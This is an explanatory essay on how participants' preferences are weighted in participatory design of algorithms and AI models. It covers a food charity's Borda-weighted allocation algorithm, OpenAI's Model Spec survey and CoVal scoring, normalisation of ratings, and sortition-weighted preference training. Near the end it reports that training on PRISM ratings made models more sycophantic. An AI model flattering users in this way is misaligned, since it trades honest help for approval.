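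The sample was narrow in other ways too. The charity's staff recruited the other groups by emailing their own contact list, and all but one of the participants were white. Of the 16 who answered a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), a study of school assignment in San Francisco, argues that collecting and combining preferences can build trust when stakeholders have fairly equal power and resources, but in Pittsburgh the people with the least power and resources did not take part.

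### Having weight without having influence

The weights participants chose don't show how often each group could change a decision. Suppose the four groups had each voted as a bloc on a yes-or-no question decided by simple majority. The staff, with 46 votes, would win if any one other group joined them, since even the donors would bring the total to 57. The other three groups could win without the staff only if they all voted together, with 54 votes.

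The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence. For each group, take every coalition that the other groups could form, including the empty one, and count those that lose without the group but win with it. With $n$ groups, the index for group $i$ is

$$B_i = \frac{\text{number of losing coalitions that group } i \text{ turns into winning ones}}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

For each group, the other three can form eight coalitions. The staff are decisive in six of them, all except the empty coalition and the one that contains all three groups. The donors, recipients and volunteers are each decisive in only two, when they join the staff alone and when they join the other two groups without the staff. The index is therefore 6/8 for the staff and 2/8 for each of the others. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives the staff half the power and the other groups one sixth each.

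So the recipients' 24 votes would give them exactly as much power as the donors' 11. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same shares here. It measures how often each group completes a majority across the possible orders in which groups could join a coalition.

Lionel Penrose invented the Banzhaf index in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to attack weighted voting on the county board of Nassau, New York. By Banzhaf's account, the six representatives had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three representatives with the most votes could pass a measure, and the other three could never affect the result.

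Under majority rule, many changes in weight have no effect, while others have a very large one. *Weighted Committee Games* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2017) shows that there are only nine truly different ways to weight four blocs, ignoring which bloc gets which weight. The charity's weights are equivalent to 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the donors gave 8 of their 11 votes to the recipients, the recipients and volunteers could win together with 51. The donors would lose all their influence, and the staff's share of power would fall from a half to a third even though they kept their 46 votes. If the staff instead gained 5 votes, they would win every time.

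The index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each group tossed a coin. At the charity, all the groups put distance among their top three factors and preferred to help poorer neighbourhoods, so they would often have voted the same way. The index therefore shows what the weights make possible, not how often the staff would get their way. The groups weren't blocs either, since volunteers, for instance, disagreed about how much travel time mattered. If all 23 models voted separately and at random, a staff member would be decisive about 45 per cent of the time and a recipient representative about 7 per cent, a larger ratio than that of their weights, 15.3 to 3.

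### Why the Borda rule brings influence closer to weight

Under the Borda rule the donors' and recipients' votes are no longer interchangeable. Suppose the staff and one ally rank three pantries a, b, c, and the other two groups rank them b, c, a. Under pairwise majority, a wins whoever the ally is. Under Borda, the result depends on the ally:

- With the recipients, a wins by 140 points to 130 for b.
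- With the volunteers, b wins by 135 to 130.
- With the donors, b wins by 143 to 114.

The ally matters because every vote widens or narrows the gap between two options' scores, even when it belongs to the losing side.

*Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) extends the Banzhaf index to choices among several options. The extended index measures how often the winner changes when one group's ranking is changed at random, scaled so that a dictator scores 1. Three groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes have equal influence when choosing between two options. With three options and the Borda rule, they score 0.68, 0.60 and 0.36. These scores are 42, 36 and 22 per cent of the total, almost the same as the groups' shares of the votes (43, 36 and 21 per cent). Under Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise contests, each group scores 0.55.

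Borda also makes it harder for one group to dominate. Suppose a bloc with share $w$ of the votes ranks a first and b second out of $m$ options, and everyone else ranks b first and a last. Then a gets $w(m-1)$ points per vote cast and b gets $w(m-2) + (1-w)(m-1)$, so a wins only if

$$w > \frac{m-1}{m}$$

In a Borda vote, the bloc needs more than half the votes to be sure of winning when there are two options, more than two thirds when there are three, and more than 91 per cent when there are twelve. The staff's 46 votes were just short of full control under majority rule, but far short of it in a Borda vote over a long list of recipients.

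The drawback, as with the three blocs of raters, is that small errors in the weights can change the winner. In the example with three pantries, the staff's ally needs at least 20⅔ votes for option a to win. The volunteers have 19, so moving 2 votes to them from the recipients would change the winner whenever the volunteers were the staff's ally. An average of 15 people's opinions could easily be off by that much. Kurz and colleagues count 5,255 distinct ways of weighting four blocs under Borda with three options, compared with nine under pairwise voting.

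### What happened to the food

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity had handled over five months in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. The index was 42 for the algorithm and 68 for the human dispatchers. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20 per cent of the donations under the algorithm and about 5 per cent under the dispatchers. The median trip was also shorter with the algorithm, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

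A random choice among eligible recipients scored 32, so the donations could be spread more evenly without voting. The participants' models did more to direct food to where it was needed. The median donation went to a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 21.6 per cent under the algorithm, compared with 18.3 per cent under the dispatchers, whose choices roughly matched the mix of recipients.

These figures come from a simulation that allowed for opening hours and types of food, but not for pantries that don't answer the phone. The researchers compared the algorithm with the dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a version in which all 23 models counted equally, so the figures don't show what effect the unequal weights had. Staff models put more emphasis on travel time and weeks since the last donation than the other groups' models did, so equal weights would probably have shifted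 some food towards poorer areas, though it's unclear how much.

Everyone interviewed said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer, and four people called the Borda method democratic. This is weak evidence for the weights themselves, because nobody experienced an alternative. One donor judged the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A volunteer who cared most about poverty, income and access to food was troubled to see how little the staff's models emphasised them. She still called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less.

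*The Right to AI* (2025), a review of nine participatory projects, lists this one's outcome as prototype algorithms. The charity's dispatchers now use a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, the study's lead author. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. The staff's models emphasised those two factors most. The tool doesn't yet use local figures on food insecurity because they are missing for some of the areas it serves. The published account of its ranking includes nothing that corresponds to the 54 votes that participants gave to the three groups other than staff.

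## OpenAI's public survey and the several meanings of equal weight

The charity's participants chose unequal weights and knew what those weights were. OpenAI assigned no weights in its public survey on the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. "Equal weight" can mean several things, and OpenAI's participants were equal in only some of them.

### The August 2025 survey

In February 2025 OpenAI reported on pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and said this work had led to some changes to the Spec. For its August survey, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India and Kenya. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they all had to read English, so people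 who can't read English had a weight of zero.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four replies to each prompt from best to worst, and explained the ranking. Participants didn't comment on the Spec itself. Models had written the replies to reflect different opinions about how to answer. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) reuses 15 of the prompts that produced high disagreement, including one from a creationist parent who wants to write to a son's teacher about evolution.

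OpenAI compared the rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec's text. On average, people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI points out that the ranker had learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec. The average also doesn't show who disagrees. If nine tenths of participants agreed with the ranker 85 per cent of the time and the other tenth only 35 per cent, the average would still be 80 per cent.

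### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the crowd. In the second, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Both methods focused on preferences that much of the crowd shared, and OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they meant.

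OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that the survey couldn't reveal, such as mass manipulation. It was also less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, which users and developers can't override.

One change OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, shows that the old wording already allowed general persuasion but didn't say that this applied to any subject. The October edition also contains an example in which the assistant writes a paragraph calling conversion therapy harmful.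 This example is not in the April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and fits the disagreement over pseudoscience, so the survey may well have prompted it.

OpenAI refused one popular request and postponed another, according to both OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted more political content tailored to individuals, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already expressed interest in allowing it, but postponed the change to do more research and build better safeguards first.

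These decisions can reasonably be defended on the grounds that participants judged each behaviour in isolation. OpenAI notes, for example, that they considered erotica without considering children's safety. Someone who sees nothing wrong with one persuasive letter to one voter may feel differently about a million of them. But this defence lets the company decide which of the participants' preferences are well enough considered to count. Participants could help bring a change up for review and the reviewers could veto it, and weighting participants equally did not change that.

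The changes took effect quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the survey process with several improvements in the September 2025 edition. The notes on later editions, up to August 2026, mention no new survey, although OpenAI still said in March 2026 that it was investing in the process. Its researchers did return to many of the same participants to test a method of scoring replies.

### How CoVal scores a reply

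A ranking shows which reply someone prefers, but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the reasons participants in the August survey gave, expressed as criteria for a good reply. After ranking the replies to a prompt, each participant saw six ready-made criteria and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant a reply should meet the criterion, a negative one meant it shouldn't, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared.

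Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. No other participant saw these, so each had one rater. After the researchers removed unusable entries, the dataset had 986 prompts, with an average of 15.4 criteria and about 17 participants per prompt.

The full version of CoVal gives a reply points for every criterion it meets. If $n$ people rated a criterion and their average rating was $\bar r$, the criterion is worth

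$$\bar r \times n^{1/4}$$

The reply's total is divided by the highest possible total. Hitzig and colleagues chose the fourth root so that criteria with more raters would count for more, with diminishing returns. The returns diminish very fast. A criterion that only its author rates, at 10, is worth $10 \times 1 = 10$ points, while one that 16 people rate 4 on average is worth $4 \times 2 = 8$. If these are the only two criteria, a reply that meets only the first scores 56 per cent, and one that meets only the second scores 44 per cent.

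Other ways of counting raters produce very different results:

| Average rating multiplied by | One author, rating of 10 | 16 raters, average of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the plain average) | 10 | 4 |
| Fourth root of the number of raters | 10 | 8 |
| Square root of the number of raters | 10 | 16 |
| Number of raters (the plain sum) | 10 | 64 |

Under the fourth root, it takes 40 people with an average rating of 4 to outweigh one author's 10 for a written-in criterion, and a typical prompt had fewer than 20 participants. The average is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of raters, $n$, so a criterion is worth the sum divided by $n^{3/4}$. With 16 raters, each point that a person awards adds one eighth of a point to the criterion's value, while each point that an author awards to a written-in criterion adds a full point.

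Support from other people can reduce a criterion's value. If a second person had rated the author's criterion 5, the average would have fallen to 7.5 and the criterion would have been worth 8.9 points instead of 10. The second rating would have to be above 6.8 to raise the criterion's value. Opposition can't lower the value of a written-in criterion, because nobody else sees it. But a ready-made criterion is worth nothing if eight people rate it 10 and eight rate it −10.

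Points for similar written-in criteria also add up. For a prompt about universal basic income, three criteria in the full version ask for evidence or examples from places that have tried it. If three authors each rated their own such criterion 10, the three criteria would be worth 30 points in total. A single criterion with the same three ratings would be worth 13. As with near-identical replies under the Borda rule, the result depends on how many entries express the same idea.

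People who write criteria therefore have an advantage. Because it comes from the number of raters, letting other participants rate the written-in criteria would remove much of it, but rescaling each person's ratings would not.

### The short version and the follow-up study

CoVal also has a short version, which usually keeps four criteria per prompt and counts them equally. A language model, with some human review, merges redundant criteria and picks the highest-rated ones that are compatible. Hitzig and colleagues remark that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. For example, on a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted the reply to include relevant Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes neither criterion, though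 it includes criteria for a neutral tone and some mention of gender equality.

The full version can therefore give a lone author more weight than 16 other people, and the short version can drop that author's criterion. Hitzig and colleagues present both versions as experiments and released the ratings partly so others could try different methods. When a prompt divides people, they recommend reporting results under alternative weights or separately for subgroups.

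In the follow-up study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different CoVal scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking more often, on about 75 per cent of pairs for both versions. The two versions ordered about 90 per cent of pairs the same way, so the choice between them made little difference for those replies. The combined ranking averaged each reply's position across raters, which is the Borda rule with equal weights, so agreement with it is weak evidence of how well the scores serve people in a minority.

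Some comparisons come out the same under almost any weights. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, GPT-5-Thinking met all four criteria in the short version and GPT-5-Chat met two. One of the criteria that GPT-5-Chat missed was to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that anyone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote that norm can reduce the criterion's weight and see whether the order of the models changes. Reducing it can't change the order here, because GPT-5-Thinking meets every criterion that GPT-5-Chat meets and two more. It stays ahead unless both of those additional criteria have a weight of zero.

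### Five readings of equal weight

The survey and CoVal satisfy some readings of "equal weight" and fail others.

| Equal weight as | What has to be equal | OpenAI's survey and CoVal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say per person | The total weight of each person's judgments | Equal for rankings of a single prompt, but some people reviewed 20 prompts and others 5 |
| Equal say per group | The total weight of each group | Unequal by country, since about a third of participants lived in the United States |
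| Equal say per unit of score range | The gap between each person's highest and lowest score | Equal for rankings, unequal for ratings |
| Equal say per unit of score spread | The standard deviation of each person's scores | Equal for rankings, unequal for ratings |
| Equal influence on results | Each person's chance of changing the outcome | Unequal for CoVal, where authors of criteria have an advantage |

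Satisfying one meaning of equal weight often violates another. If each of the 19 countries had the same total weight, countries would have an equal say, but a participant living in the United States would count for about one ninth as much as the average participant elsewhere. Equal influence can also require unequal weights, or be compatible with them, as in the Banzhaf analysis of the charity's donors and recipients.

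Under the Borda rule, anyone who ranks four replies without ties gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so everyone's scores automatically have the same range and standard deviation. However, these scores don't distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

Ratings preserve that difference, but people use rating scales in different ways. In CoVal, someone who rates criteria 9 or −9 has three times as much influence as someone who rates the same criteria 3 or −3, and the gap may reflect temperament more than conviction. A developer can correct for this by normalising the scores, which means putting them on a common scale before adding them.

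### Range and spread can disagree

Two methods of normalisation are well known. If $u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s score for reply $x$, they replace it with

$$\text{range: } \frac{u_i(x)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i} \qquad\qquad \text{spread: } \frac{u_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of the person's scores and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from that average. Subtracting the minimum or the average moves all of a person's scores by the same amount, so only the division can change which reply wins.

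Suppose raters A and B score four replies, p, q, r and s:

| Reply | Rater A | Rater B | Plain sum | Sum after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.35 |
| q | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 2.12 |
| r | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

q wins if the scores are added. Normalising by range doesn't change this, because both raters' scores already run from 0 to 10. Dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation, which is 4.26 for A and 5 for B, gives A's scores about 17 per cent more weight relative to B's. p then wins, because it needs A's scores to have only just over 5 per cent more weight.

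The standard deviations differ because B puts a large gap between more pairs of replies. B's ratings differ by 10 points on four of the six pairs (p and q, p and r, q and s, and r and s), while A's differ by 9.5 or 10 points on only the three pairs that include p. B therefore strongly affects more contests, even though both raters use the whole scale. Dividing by the standard deviation compensates for this, because a person's variance (the square of the standard deviation) is proportional to the average squared gap between pairs of replies.

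The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended the range method in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). They showed that, for preferences over gambles, only one rule satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. That rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. In place of Arrow's independence condition, they required only that redundant options not affect the result. An option is redundant if everyone considers it as good as some other option, or as some gamble among the others.

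The spread method fails this test. Suppose the developer adds an exact copy of p, which A scores 10 and B scores 0. A now has a strong preference about more of the pairs, so A's standard deviation rises to 4.82, while B's falls to 4.90. Adding the copy changes the totals to 2.14 for q and 2.07 for p, so p now loses to q. Under the range method, q wins both before and after the copy is added.

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argued in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020) that the spread method, which equalises the variance, is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. They were interested both in combining people's preferences and in weighing moral theories against one another. They gave two proofs that the method has desirable properties the other methods lack, but also showed that different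 assumptions would lead to different methods.

One weakness of the range method is that it uses only a person's highest and lowest scores. Suppose the developer adds a dreadful fifth reply, which A scores −10 and B scores 0. A's range doubles, so A loses half of their influence on the contests between the original four replies, although nobody wants the new one. Under the spread method A loses about a third, which is still a large penalty for disliking a reply that was never going to win.

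The spread method also has a strategic weakness. In the original example, B likes q and r equally and gets neither. If B pretends that r is worthless, B's standard deviation falls to 4.33 and B's score for q counts for more. Reply q then beats p by 2.43 to 2.35. The method gives more influence to people who concentrate their support on one reply, so a person can gain by hiding support for the others.

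### What neither method measures

The main objection to both methods is that neither measures how much people care. If B's scores had been 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, either normalisation would turn them into the same numbers as 0, 10, 10 and 0, so a rater who can barely tell the replies apart would have as much say as before.

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the units in which each person's utility is measured. Normalising fixes them by assuming that everyone's preferences have the same range, or the same spread. Someone who thinks people with more at stake should get more weight will see this as a serious error. As a claim about welfare, the assumption is clearly false in many cases. Normalising is easier to defend as a rule about fairness that entitles each person to the same say whatever their stake, just as a voter with little interest in an election gets a full ballot.

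Unadjusted scores don't reliably measure how much participants care either. CoVal treats the size of a rating as a sign of this, but participants had no common standard for what a 10 meant. Someone who rates everything 10 may care a great deal or may just tend to give high ratings.

A developer can recover some information about intensity by normalising each person's scores across many prompts instead of within each one. Suppose two raters prefer opposite replies to each of two prompts, one on financial aid and one on tone. The first rater's scores for the competing replies differ by 10 points on financial aid and 1 point on tone, while the second rater's differ by 3 and 9. If the developer normalises within each prompt, every gap becomes 1 and both prompts end in a tie. If the developer divides by each person's largest gap across both prompts, the first rater's gaps become 1 and 0.1, and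 the second rater's become 0.33 and 1. The first rater's preferred reply then wins on financial aid and the second rater's wins on tone, so each gets their way on the prompt they care about more.

This only compares how much different prompts matter to the same person. A student who needs the financial aid advice to afford college would still have the same overall say as a user who finds it slightly tedious, even if nothing else in the survey mattered much to either of them.

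## Weighting raters so that they match a population

If every participant has equal weight, the combined result reflects whatever mix of people signed up. In February 2026 Sana and colleagues proposed Democratic Preference Optimization, which corrects the mix with sortition, a lottery that chooses a panel to match a population on set traits. Citizens' assemblies already use sortition, and one led to Ireland's legalisation of abortion in 2018, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). Sana and colleagues run the lottery on the raters who train a language model, and can turn each rater's chance of selection into a weight.

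### The pool

The raters come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. These participants wrote their own prompts, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued the conversation with their favourite model, rating two replies at each turn.

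Kirk and colleagues wanted a diverse pool, and theirs was more diverse than earlier ones, with participants born in 75 countries. But 42 per cent were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, half were under 35, 59 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, and everyone had to know English. About half were non-religious, whereas about three in ten US adults have no religious affiliation.

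### The lottery

Sana and colleagues wanted the raters to resemble US adults, so they set quotas on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a category with 30 per cent of US adults had to make up between 27 and 33 per cent of the panel. The largest panel the pool could supply under these quotas had 145 members.

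Many possible panels meet the quotas, and a procedure called Leximin sets the probability of choosing each one. It makes the lowest chance that any person has of being selected as high as possible, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. People who match on all seven traits have the same chance.

Suppose a pool has 80 men and 20 women, and a panel of ten needs five of each. Each man's chance of being selected is 5/80, or 1/16, and each woman's is 5/20, or 1/4. If we use these chances as weights, each woman has four times the weight of each man, and the two groups have the same total weight.

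The same arithmetic produces large age weights in PRISM. People aged 65 or over make up roughly a fifth of US adults, so their quota is about 29 of the 145 seats, but only 106 people in the pool are that old. The quota for under-35s is about 44 seats, and 751 people in the pool are in that age group. An older rater's average chance of selection is therefore nearly five times a young rater's, because few older people signed up. Favouring the young would require changing the quotas.

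Quotas alone don't determine the weights when there are several traits. Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman, one of them younger and the other older. The pool has one younger man, one older woman, nine older men and nine younger women. Leximin gives all 20 people the same chance, one in ten. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes the most random lottery that the quotas allow, which here makes all 82 valid panels equally likely. The younger man and the older woman appear together in only one of those panels, while everyone else appears in nine, so these two would have one ninth of the others' weight.

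Under Leximin, people can also raise their chance of being selected by lying about their traits. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) traces this weakness to the way Leximin raises low chances without limiting high ones. In the pool of 80 men and 20 women, a man who registered as a woman would almost quadruple his chance, from 1/16 to 5/21. PRISM's participants had no incentive to lie, because they described themselves before anyone had proposed these weights, but future raters might have one. An alternative called Minimax holds down the highest chances, but it often leaves many people with no chance.

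### One panel, or a weight for everyone

Sana and colleagues tested two ways of using the lottery. Hard Panel draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. Soft Panel keeps everybody and uses each rater's chance of selection, $\pi_i$, as the weight in the loss. If $L_i$ is the average loss on rater $i$'s comparisons, $S$ is the panel and $k$ is its size, then

$$L_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i $$

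Rater $i$ is on the panel with probability $\pi_i$, and these probabilities add up to $k$ because every draw fills $k$ seats. The average of the hard loss over all possible draws therefore equals the soft loss. In the example with 100 people, Hard Panel gives ten of them a tenth of the total weight each and the other 90 nothing. Soft Panel gives each man 1/160 of the total weight and each woman 1/40.

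The loss divides by $N_i$, the number of comparisons rater $i$ made, so each $L_i$ is an average and a rater's influence doesn't grow with the number of comparisons they made. Sana and colleagues call this "one person, one voice". The number of comparisons per rater varies a lot in PRISM because every pair of replies with different scores counts as one. A turn with four replies yields up to six comparisons, and a turn with two replies yields up to one. Someone who held a single two-turn conversation could supply up to 7 comparisons, while someone who held six ten-turn conversations could supply up to 90.

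Leaving out the division can undo the quotas. Suppose each of the 80 men made 40 comparisons and each of the 20 women made 10. Using the sortition weights without the division, the men's total weight is 80 × 1/16 × 40 = 200 and the women's is 20 × 1/4 × 10 = 50. Women would have 20 per cent of the weight, the same as their share of the unbalanced pool.

Weighting every comparison equally can give a handful of people most of the influence. Kirk and colleagues note that in one early dataset, 28 people supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback. Weighting every person equally has a drawback too, because one careless click is half the contribution of someone who made only two comparisons. The choice doesn't always matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* calculates one of its measures both ways, and the results differ by less than one point in every category.

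### Which models came out ahead

Sana and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the two panel schemes, they tested an untrained base model, a model trained on all of PRISM without weighting, and one trained on US-Rep, a subset of 230 Americans that PRISM's creators had matched to the census.

The comparison of the models used a constitution of 75 clauses from a broadly representative group of US adults. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The table shows Borda points per ranking, from 0 to 4, so an average model scores 2.

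| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Points, 1B | Points, 3B | Points, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The order was the same at every size, and six ways of combining the rankings agreed on it for the largest model. The lead of Soft Panel over unweighted training grew with size, from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076 points, and the lead of Hard Panel over US-Rep grew from 0.16 to 0.34. (The largest model also belongs to a different Llama release from the other two, so size may not be the only cause.)

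Soft Panel's advantage is small. At the largest size, its answers beat the unweighted model's 52 per cent of the time. Soft Panel also differs from the unweighted model in two ways, since it uses quotas and applies weights per person rather than per comparison. A model trained with equal weights and the division by $N_i$ would have separated the two effects, but none of the five conditions used this combination.

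Hard Panel's much larger advantage is harder to attribute to representation. Its loss is the same as Soft Panel's on average, so if the advantage came from matching the population, the two should have performed about equally well. Some difference is possible because averaging many trained models isn't the same as training one model on the average loss. Sana and colleagues suggest that Hard Panel may have beaten US-Rep because Leximin protects people with rare traits. But that protection applies to people's chances of being selected before the draw, and Soft Panel, which uses those chances directly, gained the least from them.

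Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 training updates, which amounts to 2 passes through the full dataset but about 12 through US-Rep and 20 through the Hard Panel data. The ranking follows the number of passes. To check whether larger changes to the model explained the result, Sana and colleagues retrained the two models that had less data, using fewer updates. The order held and the gaps shrank slightly, but these models still made about 12 and 7 passes. Training on 145 raters chosen at random would be a better test. Drawing several panels would also help, because the published margins of error cover variation in the judge's rankings but not variation from one panel draw to another.

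### How well the panel stands in for Americans

The quotas apply to one trait at a time. A panel of ten that needs five women and five people under 45 could consist of five young women and five older men, with no young men. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes quotas on combinations of traits, such as gender and race together, but these need a pool that includes people with each required combination. When Kirk and colleagues tried to match their US sample to the census on combinations of age, ethnicity and gender, they found no Asian women aged 45 to 54, and weighting cannot make up for an empty group. Their US-Rep subset still differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points for some groups.

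Most of the panel wasn't American either. Only 56 of the 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the British one. Sana and colleagues accepted this in order to have enough people to choose from. Since nationality wasn't one of the seven traits, the lottery treats a British rater and an American with the same age, religion and so on as interchangeable. PRISM gives some reason to doubt this. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than among participants as a whole. (Whether a global system should give equal weight to nations or to persons is a separate question.)

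The constitution used for scoring comes from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. The participants matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, and screening questions removed anyone unfamiliar with generative AI.

The votes didn't count equally. Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If 95 per cent of a 90-member group and 50 per cent of a 10-member group support a statement, it has 90.5 per cent support overall but scores only 0.475. The cut-off was about 0.72, so either group, whatever its size, could block a statement. This protects minorities, but it also means that the benchmark for a method based on population shares came from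 a procedure that deliberately departs from those shares.

The quotas and the constitution are both meant to represent US adults, so a good score can show at most that a model moved closer to their views. Even this is uncertain, because the statements that passed the cut-off, such as that the chatbot should be friendly and easy to understand, had broad support. Raters from almost any country might push a model the same way. Questions on which Americans differ from other people, or from one another, would test the weights better.

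### Does it matter who rates?

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of representation more directly, by letting samples of participants choose a model and measuring how well everyone else liked it. Among US participants, samples of 100 men tended to choose models that the population liked less than the ones representative samples chose. Samples of 100 white people appeared to do better than representative samples did for the population on average, but worse for non-white people. A developer who cared only about average satisfaction might therefore prefer an unrepresentative panel. Even the best model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a US participant's first choice when shown with three others.

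Technical choices may matter more than who does the rating. Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained seven models on different versions of the data, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

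| Choice | Further reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Female raters instead of male raters | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | 0.044 |
| Keeping every rating instead of the majority verdict | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO, another training method | 0.139 |

The first row compares an all-female group with an all-male one, but reweighting a mixed pool changes the score much less. If the effect is proportional to women's share of the weight, raising that share from 20 to 50 per cent would reduce the score by about 0.01.

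Keeping every rating also gave the model more data, since about three people rated each reply. But averaging the ratings into one number per reply reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all (0.242), while majority voting reduced it by 0.158. Most of the loss from majority voting therefore seems to come from discarding minority judgments, not from having fewer examples. A developer could weight a pool of raters perfectly and still lose much of the benefit by keeping only the majority verdict on each comparison.

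Models trained on liberal raters' judgments, however, scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' judgments, and models trained on white raters' judgments scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' judgments. These gaps don't show that liberal or white raters deserve more weight. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same replies as more emotionally aware, so the groups partly disagreed about what emotional awareness is, and GPT-4o-mini's scores are only another judgment of it. Political orientation was also not one of the seven traits in Sana and colleagues' quotas.

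Evidence from personalised models also suggests that reweighting has modest effects. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to models trained on their earlier ratings. People preferred a model trained on everyone's ratings to a generic one, but adapting it to each person's own ratings added little. Personalisation tailors a model to people's preferences much more closely than any change in demographic weights would, though a few dozen comparisons per person may be too few to learn how someone's preferences differ from other people's. Training on PRISM also made the models more sycophantic, which people liked in short conversations, so even a perfectly representative panel could reward sycophancy.

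### Matching shares of opinion

Using demographic weights means assuming that people who share traits also share views to some extent. Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within every group they examined. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ignore demographics and try to match the distribution of opinions. If 40 per cent of raters like a certain reply best, the model should give that reply about 40 per cent of the time.

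In ordinary training, if 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two replies and the developer optimises fully for the reward, the model always gives that reply. If that share falls to 49 per cent, the model always gives the other one. Choosing a maximal lottery has the same effect when there are only two replies.

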